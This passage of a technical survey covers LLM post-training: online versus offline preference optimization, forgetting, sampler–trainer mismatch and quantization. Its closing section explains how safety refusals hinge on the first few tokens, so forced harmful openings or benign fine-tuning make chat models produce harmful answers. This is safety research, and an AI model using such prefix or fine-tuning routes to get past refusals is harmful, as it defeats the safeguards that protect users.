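The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01 even though the preferred answer is now half as likely. The calculation does not include the answers that users nearly always see. Those answers also change, because a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, but nothing in the loss makes them improve.

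*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two recorded answers in each preference pair and found that it fell steadily during training. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the data, though some of those may be good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the best answers are missing from the pairs, the loss contains no explicit signal to raise their probability.

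RLHF normally adds a penalty for the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on responses the current model writes. If the model drifts toward text the starting model would hardly ever produce, it samples that text and incurs the penalty. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO lacks this protection when its preference pairs cover only some of the possible answers, so a model trained with DPO can end up writing responses that the starting model never would.

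### Online and offline training compared

Training is *online* if the model keeps writing new responses for the grader and *offline* if the responses are fixed in advance. In 2024, two groups studied how much the difference matters.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained online and offline models with the same prompts and the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO. An 11-billion-parameter model labeled the recorded pairs in place of human judges. The offline models, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. For the online models, a second preference model of the same size was trained on the labels and then used to judge pairs that the model in training had just written.

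On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online models generally won more comparisons than the offline models at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Both kinds got better and then worse as they moved further from the starting model, because each was optimizing an imperfect substitute for the judge. The online models did better even though their labels came from a weaker judge.

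Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair of answers from an online run and trained an offline model on them in random order. This helped little, except on the chat data, where it nearly closed the gap with online training. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. Training on pairs of much better answers, written by the finished online model, barely improved the starting model. Pairs worked better if at least one answer came from the starting model, so the results depended on how close the text was to what the learner currently writes. This resembles the distillation results in which a student learned more from its own initial responses than from its teacher's.

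The offline models learned their training objective, picking the preferred answer in 60 to 70% of the recorded pairs. The online models did slightly worse than chance on those pairs but wrote better answers. In every run, the preferred answers in the data became less probable, most steeply in the offline runs.

Some of the gap between online and offline training comes from the type of loss. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the better answer of each pair, offline training on the shuffled online data worked as well as online training. The gap also narrowed, though slowly, as they increased the model size to 11 billion parameters. These models are old and fairly small, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

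Whether fresh samples help also depends on how often the starting model already writes good answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how often the model generated new responses. In one task the reward favored very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and more frequent sampling gave faster learning and higher rewards. In another it favored answers of average length, and the frequency hardly mattered. A fixed set of responses contains plenty of good answers if the starting model writes them often. Otherwise, training has to change the model step by step, and along the way the model produces responses that the original set lacked.

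Online training is a matter of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a semi-online form of DPO in which the model writes a new set of responses every $s$ updates. Setting $s = 1$ makes it fully online.

### Why the same optimum is easier to reach online

In preference training, the advantage of using the model's own samples is puzzling. The reward model learned from the same recorded pairs that DPO uses, so its grades for new responses can't add information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with the reward model and DPO produce the same model.

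The proof treats a policy as a kind of reward model, with the log-probability of a response as its reward. The standard model of comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry, says that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$. Online training first finds the reward function $r$ that best explains the recorded choices. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are. The solution to this second step is

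$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')}}.$$

Suppose the best reward function is the log-probability of some policy $\hat\pi$. Then $e^{r} = \hat\pi$, which sums to one, so the second step returns $\hat\pi$. Fitting a policy directly to the recorded choices would also have found $\hat\pi$. By the same argument, with a KL penalty in place of entropy and some further assumptions, RLHF and DPO share their optima.

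The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* did not support this. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, plus a layer to produce a score, and was trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the preference pair.

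| Training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% |
| The same, then DPO | 49.7% |
| The same, then DPO with two passes over the data | 52.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then online DPO | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% |

Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. Networks tend to need less data to learn simpler functions. The reward model therefore learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to learn the policy, which is more complicated, from the same limited number of pairs. The two methods have the same best solution given unlimited data and perfect optimization, but they make different errors with a finite dataset.

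This predicts that the online advantage will vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and it did in two tests. In the first, which used two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. The second rewarded overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could copy it. The scores were 0.352 online and 0.354 offline.

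Neither test is decisive. A two-word summary leaves a model almost no room to drift into unfamiliar prefixes, so exposure bias would also explain the result. The hidden-reference test avoids this problem by keeping summaries at their normal length, but a reward model that can't see the reference may grade too poorly to improve any model. Swamy and colleagues set exposure bias aside partly because a language model can't delete its mistakes. That reason is weak for models that correct themselves in words, though it may well hold for short summaries.

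The puzzle also applies only to learned reward models. When a test suite or proof checker grades a new response, it provides information about the task that was not in any dataset. This gives reinforcement learning on code and mathematics an advantage that the equivalence theorem doesn't cover.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training a model on its own samples also seems to preserve more of its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from stronger models or GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks.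 As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

How far a model had moved from its starting point on the new task predicted how much it forgot. This distance was measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in an image-recognition task small enough to repeat hundreds of times, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change to the weights was a much poorer predictor.

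Reinforcement learning may stay closer to the starting model because a task usually has several acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers A and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. The nearest policy that is always right keeps A and B in their original ratio, at 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on samples from the new policy, is $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ nats. If a demonstrator always writes B, a model that copies the demonstrator has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized policy gradient ends at the nearest successful policy. A real policy gradient only tends toward it. In this example, it raises A's logit three times as much as B's, so A's share of the correct answers grows.

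One study tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning because it trains on on-policy samples or because it makes wrong answers less likely. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's correct responses caused as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that pushed down wrong answers caused about as much as fine-tuning. In an image task, fine-tuning on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model beat reinforcement learning, so a model doesn't have to generate its own training data if the data are close enough to what it would have generated.

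Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then measured accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models:

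| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

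Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty isn't the main reason reinforcement learning limits forgetting. In a simulation, the model did begin to forget under reinforcement learning when the new behavior was far from anything it did at the start.

KL divergence correlated less strongly with forgetting here, at 0.52 across 18 combinations of two small models, three tasks and three training methods. This is partly because the divergences differ greatly in scale between tasks. Fine-tuning on Countdown produced values of about 800 to 1,250, while every other run stayed below 75. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation is about 0.62. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting for every model and task. Between the two kinds of fine-tuning, however, the one with the larger divergence often had less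 forgetting.

One of those two kinds, training on the starting model's own correct responses, caused a lot of forgetting, which is a problem for a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Those responses come from the nearest successful policy, the equivalent of A and B at 0.75 and 0.25, so a model that matched them should have forgotten very little. But on instruction following, the small Llama model moved 52.4 from its starting point, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. It may have moved so far because it overfitted to a limited set of responses. Most of the forgetting disappeared when Chen and colleagues had the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts.

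Other studies suggest that the source of the samples and the KL divergence each explain only part of the forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often less on another, though each comparison included only six models. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted by almost exactly the same amount on a different measure of distance. The fine-tuned model kept 83% of its earlier performance, and the model trained by on-policy distillation kept 95%. According to *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a simple one-token classifier can forget even when every demonstration is correct, because it also learns the demonstrator's arbitrary preferences among correct labels.

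In distillation, the learning rate (the size of each update) may affect forgetting more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that a lower rate removed most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy when students minimized forward KL. At equal learning rates, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. Chen and colleagues had also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting when they fine-tuned models on their own responses, but the models then learned the new task less well. On-policy reinforcement learning therefore causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in these tests, but on-policy data alone don't guarantee less forgetting.

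### Behavior that never appears in the samples

The policy gradient averages over the model's own responses, so it gives no direct feedback on anything the model doesn't write. Suppose a model does something harmful in one response in a million. In 100,000 training samples, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

In about nine training runs out of ten, the grader never sees the harmful behavior. If the model then writes a billion responses for users and the behavior occurs at the same rate, it will appear in about 1,000 of them.

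A larger penalty raises the average gradient, but it has no effect in a run where the behavior never appears. If the behavior occurs once in a million samples, a run needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and a single example might not change the model much. A run with no examples also doesn't prove that the behavior is rare enough. Seeing none in 100,000 samples is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as three in 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion responses.

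The behavior may still become more or less common, because training on other responses changes the same weights, but the samples can't show which.

Rare good behavior poses the same difficulty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward under which a model learns nothing if it has almost no chance of reaching the reference answer. Using the logarithm of the answer's probability as the reward adds a term that works like supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, but someone has to supply that answer. Developers can also sample from a prompt that makes the behavior more likely, or write examples by hand. All three methods train the model on text it would rarely have produced from the ordinary prompt. This lets training cover the rare behavior, but makes the training text less like what the model produces in deployment.

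### The match holds only for the training prompts

On-policy training uses the model's real token probabilities, but developers choose the prompts. Even the online models in the comparison by Tang and colleagues answered prompts from a fixed dataset.

This can matter more than the number of samples. Suppose the model never shows the harmful behavior in response to ordinary requests, but shows it in 10% of its answers to an unusual kind of request. If one in 100,000 user requests is of that kind, the overall rate is again one in a million. If the training prompts include none of the unusual kind, even a trillion samples will not produce an example. If they include one and the model answers it 100 times, about ten answers will show the behavior.

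Standard algorithms measure the KL penalty only on prompts from the current task, so it doesn't limit how much the model changes on other tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model's loss of reward on an earlier task is limited by its KL divergence from the old model on prefixes the old model wrote for that task. A small divergence on the current task's prompts may still go with little forgetting, as it did in *RL's Razor*.

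For agents, the same restriction applies to tools and users. A coding agent that writes its own commands and reads real replies to them is training fully on-policy, but if its test suite always works, it gets no practice with one that hangs or reports the wrong result. Safety training that leaves out agent settings has a similar gap.

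## When the model that samples differs from the model being trained

A model in reinforcement learning rarely learns from exactly its own samples, even on its training prompts. One program, the *sampler*, writes the responses, and another, the *trainer*, computes the gradients. Developers keep them separate because writing text token by token and processing a finished response in one pass each run fastest on software built for that job. The policy gradient assumes that both programs give every token the same probability, but in practice the probabilities differ.

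Part of the difference comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a four-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 makes 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) makes 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. The errors are far smaller with 16-bit numbers, but the sampler and the trainer still add numbers in different orders, and some samplers use eight-bit numbers to save time.

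The effect on most tokens is tiny. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared the sampler and the trainer on a sentence beginning "The problem states that", generated by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two programs agreed closely on most of the words, but after "states" the sampler's most probable token was "that", while the trainer gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

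The sampler may also have older weights than the trainer. Some agent sessions finish in minutes and others take hours or days, so waiting for the slowest one would leave much of the hardware idle. Many systems therefore let the sampler keep generating text while the trainer updates the model, and periodically copy the new weights to the sampler.

### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by computing a third probability. Let $\mu$ be the sampler's policy, $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's policy with its current weights, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that results from running the trainer's program with the sampler's weights. For token $y_t$ at prefix $s_t$,

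$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.25. The trainer's program gives it 0.24 with the same weights and 0.30 with the current weights. The policy lag is $\log(0.30/0.24) \approx 0.22$ nats and the numerical discrepancy is $\log(0.24/0.25) \approx -0.04$ nats, for a total of 0.18 nats.

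In training runs with an eight-bit sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout, because it depends on the sampling and training programs and hardly at all on how long training has lasted. When the sampler instead kept its initial weights, the policy lag grew about a hundredfold within 40 updates.

Policy lag grows as the trainer's weights change. The old responses become less like what the model would now write, so an update computed from them contains a larger error. That error can move the weights further from the sampler's, which increases the lag at the next update. Copying the new weights to the sampler resets the lag to zero.

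Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured when this loop makes training collapse. They trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters and copied the weights to the sampler every 8, 16 or 32 updates. In the main experiment, runs stayed stable if the copying interval times the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and collapsed if it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the copying interval therefore roughly halves the highest stable learning rate.

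Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Collapse took 32 updates at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and 320 at $10^{-7}$. Some of these runs improved at first, so a few hundred good updates don't show that a setup is stable.

### How a constant discrepancy does cumulative damage

Marek and Ryabinin imagine a grader that gives every response a reward of 1. With on-policy samples, the average gradient would be zero. Suppose instead that after "12 × 15 =" the trainer gives "180" a probability of 0.30 and the sampler gives it 0.25. The average gradient on the token's logit is the sampler's probability minus the trainer's, or −0.05, so training lowers the trainer's probability toward 0.25. The system then copies the new weights to the sampler, where rounding lowers the probability again, perhaps to 0.21, and further training lowers the trainer's probability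 toward that value.

Training on samples from a slightly wrong copy of the model in effect distills the model toward that copy, which has been called *drift*. Distillation from a fixed teacher stops when the student matches the teacher, but here the teacher is a copy of the student and changes with it. This may explain why supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, while reinforcement learning can fail because of rounding errors.

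Subtracting each prompt's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. Expected reward is still above average for a prefix that is on the way to a right answer and below average for one that contains a mistake, so the reward at those prefixes doesn't average to zero after the subtraction.

To isolate the effect of the numerical discrepancy, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one update per batch, so there was no policy lag. With a standard sampler, the training reward began to decline after 280 updates and fell from 0.574 to 0.255, whereas with VeXact it rose to 0.753.

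Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same model with an eight-bit sampler and no correction, and training stayed stable for 800 updates. Plain policy gradient collapsed only when they also stored the sampler's intermediate results for earlier tokens in four-bit numbers, and it did so within 200 updates. The outcomes may differ from those of Zhong and colleagues because Marek and Ryabinin's model wrote short responses, while Zhong and colleagues allowed about 20,000 tokens.

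### Importance weights on long responses

The standard correction for samples from the wrong policy is to weight them. The *importance ratio* of a response is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

If the trainer is twice as likely as the sampler to write a response, that response counts double in the update. On average this gives exactly the on-policy gradient, provided the sampler can produce everything the trainer might write. However, a few responses may get most of the weight, and the update is then very noisy. The *effective sample size* measures this. For $N$ responses, it is the following fraction of $N$:

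$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}.$$

The fraction is 1 if all the weights are equal and $1/N$ if a single response has all the weight.

The ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. If each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sum over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.01\sqrt{T}$. For a normally distributed sum, the effective sample size is $e^{-\sigma^2}$:

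| Tokens in the response | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.005% |

When responses are 40,000 tokens long, a batch of 500 is worth about nine. Doubling the noise per token has the same effect as making responses four times as long. The loss is even greater if the errors within a response tend to go in the same direction, because their sum then grows faster than the square root of the length.

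### What a per-token ratio leaves uncorrected

Most systems avoid the long product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. With the same noise, the effective sample size for tokens is 99.99% at any length. But, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this ratio corrects the choice of the next token at a given prefix and does not change how often each prefix occurs. The average gradient becomes

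$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu^t}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)} \big[\, Q_\mu(s, a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big].$$

The token $a$ now correctly follows the trainer's policy, but the prefixes still come from the sampler's distribution $d_\mu^t$. $Q_\mu$ is also still the average reward when the sampler, not the trainer, generates the tokens after $a$. Exposure bias is the same kind of mismatch, except that its prefixes come from human-written training text instead of the old sampler.

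In the toy language, suppose the sampler writes a second B after the first with probability 0.1, but updates have since lowered the trainer's probability to 0.01. The prefix BB then appears in the training samples ten times too often. If the two policies agree on what follows BB, the ratio for the third token is 1, so that token still gets full weight in all of those samples.

Multiplying in the ratios of all the earlier tokens would correct this but bring back the noise of the long product. If the trainer has started to write prefixes that the sampler almost never writes, no practical weighting will help, because the batch contains no examples of them.

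### Experiments on small Qwen3 models

Li and colleagues compared several corrections on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 40 updates and three runs per method. The eight-bit sampler had current weights, while the stale sampler used 16-bit numbers and kept its initial weights throughout. They measured deviation as the KL divergence from a model trained on-policy, divided by the divergence between two separate on-policy runs. A deviation of 1 equals the ordinary variation between runs.

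One of the corrections is *score centering*, which Marek and Ryabinin developed to remove drift. At each prefix it subtracts the average gradient that the sampler's token probabilities would produce under a constant reward. These are the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at an accuracy of 8.2%:

| Correction | 8-bit sampler: deviation | 8-bit sampler: accuracy | Stale sampler: deviation | Stale sampler: accuracy |
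|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training, for comparison | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| None (plain policy gradient) | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Per-token ratios, capped at 2 | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Capped ratios and centering | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

With the eight-bit sampler, plain policy gradient ended 20 points below on-policy training, and each correction in the table closed most or all of that gap. With the stale sampler, even the best correction closed only part of the gap. Score centering did poorly there because it removes drift, but the model still learns from the old policy's token choices.

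In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with capped ratios broke down at update 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. The deviation was 1.4 at update 10, 24 at update 20 and 152 at update 30. Accuracy ended at 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% for on-policy training. With normally distributed noise, the effective sample size would have stayed above one half until update 14, but it fell sooner because a few tokens had very large ratios. This effective sample size is calculated over tokens rather than responses, so the breakdown occurred even without multiplying ratios across a long response.

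Keeping the same weights for 40 updates is an extreme test. Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, in which the sampler got new weights after every update and was never more than four versions behind. In single runs, training with capped ratios then reached 52.9%, close to the 56.8% of on-policy training, while plain policy gradient still fell to zero.

Deviation doesn't reliably predict accuracy, however. When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained using score centering with a stale sampler, its deviation ended at 89 times the ordinary variation, but the model scored 51.4%, within half a point of the best correction.

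### Fixes in the engine

Engineers can reduce the numerical discrepancy at its source. VeXact uses the same model code for sampling and training, and adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many responses the hardware processes together. Marek and Ryabinin also cite evidence that switching both sampling and training from the BF16 number format to the more precise FP16 greatly reduces the discrepancy.

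Mixture-of-experts models need an additional fix because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones they use. The trainer can avoid this by replaying the expert choices recorded during sampling. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that does this. It also uses one engine and one set of weights for sampling and training, and computes the final layer's outputs in 32-bit numbers. The system still has policy lag, because sampling runs ahead of training.

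Some mismatches come from passing the trainer the wrong probabilities or tokens. Suppose top-p sampling keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.8. A token with probability 0.4 is then sampled with probability 0.5, so if the sampler returns 0.4, the importance ratio is wrong. Converting the response to text and back can also give the trainer different tokens from those the sampler generated. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the probabilities used for sampling and passing the original tokens to the trainer.

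Engine fixes such as keeping the order of operations constant and using more precise numbers slow down sampling. Giving up eight-bit sampling altogether would lose much of the speed that led developers to use a separate sampler.

### Fixes in the algorithm

Capping the ratios limits noise but brings back some drift, and a fixed cap doesn't reliably target the largest disagreements. If the trainer gives a token probability 0.99 and the sampler gives it 0.495, the ratio is 2, so a cap of 2 changes nothing, although the odds differ by a factor of 100. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.009, the ratio exceeds 2 and the cap applies, although the odds differ by a factor of only 2.2. Yu and colleagues therefore use a tighter cap for tokens to which the trainer gives higher probability. This method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models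 they tested.

Clipping, which GRPO takes from the older algorithm PPO, drops a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction the reward favors. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO still worked with a stale sampler but collapsed with an eight-bit one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ratio's denominator. If it is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio includes the policy lag but not the numerical discrepancy, so clipping can limit only the lag. In their own PPO runs, the denominator was the trainer's policy just before each batch, so the ratio left out both effects, and accuracy with the stale sampler fell to zero.

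Developers can also combine corrections. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Zhong and colleagues capped the token ratios and discarded whole responses with a large total mismatch. The results closely tracked those of VeXact, a sampler without numerical discrepancy, but the compute used to generate the discarded responses was wasted.

Li and colleagues propose clipping the policy lag, centering the numerical discrepancy, and copying new weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. With this method, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler reached 51.9% accuracy, and each run needed only one copy. Without that copy, two of the three runs fell below the model's starting accuracy.

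KL divergence measured on the sampler's prefixes did not reveal the two failures. On the failed models' own responses, about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. The stale sampler hardly ever produced such tokens, so correcting its samples could not prevent the failures.

The combined method took 113 seconds per update, compared with 50 for on-policy training, while copying the weights took about a second. For responses this short, at most 377 tokens, copying the weights at every update is clearly better. Corrections for policy lag are more useful when slow responses would otherwise hold up training.

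Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use a loss that does not assume on-policy samples. Their objective is a high reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the sampler. The best policy $\pi^*$ for that objective satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, which they estimate from the sampler's rewards. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. The equation holds for every response, whichever policy wrote it, so the method needs no importance weights.

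On programming tasks, the sampler fell as many as 400 updates behind the model being trained. That model still matched DeepCoder, and it used about a third as many generated responses as DeepCoder, which was trained with a version of GRPO. The method also beat GRPO with importance weights on three mathematics competitions. Old samples therefore need not harm training if the loss suits them. But training can check the equation only on responses the sampler writes, so the method provides no examples of prefixes the sampler never reaches.

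### Changed sampling settings and compressed models

A model can also become a different policy after training if its decoding rule changes, because the decoding rule is part of the policy. Suppose one token has probability 0.001 and another has the remaining 0.999. Raising the temperature from 1 in training to 1.5 in deployment would increase the rare token's probability to about 0.01, so it would appear about ten times as often in answers to users as in training samples. Arora and colleagues found that the decoding rule alone greatly affected how errors accumulated in GPT-2.

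Compressing a network changes the probabilities it computes. *Quantization* saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) that four bits per weight often preserve performance, so they tested averages of 2.79 and 1.88 bits. After simple rounding to that precision, four small models answered almost no mathematics or code problems correctly. The researchers then trained the compressed models to match uncompressed teachers on fixed text.

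This restored 88% of the original performance on short questions, where the models only had to rank given answers, but just 35% on MATH-500, a set of math problems that require written solutions. Across the six Qwen3 setups, recovery was lower on tasks where the original models wrote longer answers, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure bias, which rounding makes worse by changing some of the tokens the compressed model writes. Next they used on-policy distillation, with the compressed model writing the responses exactly as it would in use. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.79 bits per weight, the results on MATH-500 were:

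| Model | Accuracy | Responses ending in repetition | Responses that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.2% | 12% | 27% |
| Compressed, trained on fixed text | 10.4% | 70% | 95% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 24.2% | 17% | 53% |

Across all four models, the second stage raised MATH-500 performance from 35% to 70% of its original level. Chen and colleagues also compared this stage, on-policy distillation, with more training on teacher-written text, using the same prompts and number of updates. On-policy distillation did better in all 16 comparisons. The largest difference was on MATH-500, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% with on-policy distillation and 23.2% with more training on teacher-written text. Training two or three times as long on fixed text hardly helped.

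That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes, because the on-policy models also received rewards for correct answers. It also used the same learning rate for both methods, and Xie and colleagues had found that tuning the rate separately for each method removed much of the published advantage of on-policy distillation. The drop in repetition fits the exposure-bias explanation, but rewarding correct answers would also make a model less likely to loop until it runs out of tokens.

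## Safety training and the situations it does not cover

Safety training has left gaps in both kinds of state, prefixes and starting situations. Its examples almost never included an answer that began badly and then stopped. For years they also consisted mostly of chat, although developers now use the same models as agents.

### Refusals that depended on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a seven-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The models refused nearly all of 330 harmful requests, and about 96% of their answers opened with one of a few stock phrases such as "I cannot". The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests. When the researchers made the base models begin their answers with "I apologize,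 but I cannot", those rates fell to about 2% and 1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to help.

Safety training could get most of its effect by changing only how an answer begins, and it largely did so in the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied. They took harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them, so a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted nearly the same continuation as the base model.

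The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If $h_1$, the first token of a harmful answer, has a probability of one in a million, the whole answer is at least that rare, even if the model would always finish the answer once it had started. A test that samples responses from the beginning can therefore hardly detect how likely the model is to continue a harmful answer after its first token.

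The usual training methods don't cover this situation either. People who write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to start helping with something harmful and then break off. In RLHF the model generates its own responses, but once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so the grader has none to penalize. In the toy language, a model could likewise learn to avoid the prefix BB without learning what to do after it.

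The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% when the opening of the answer had already gone wrong. Someone usually produces such openings deliberately, but they can also occur by chance, particularly if the decoding rule makes unlikely first tokens more probable.

Refusals that depend on a few tokens are also easy to lose in later training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless summaries of conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues used a training loss that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarized almost as well. Gemma's rate barely changed with either loss.

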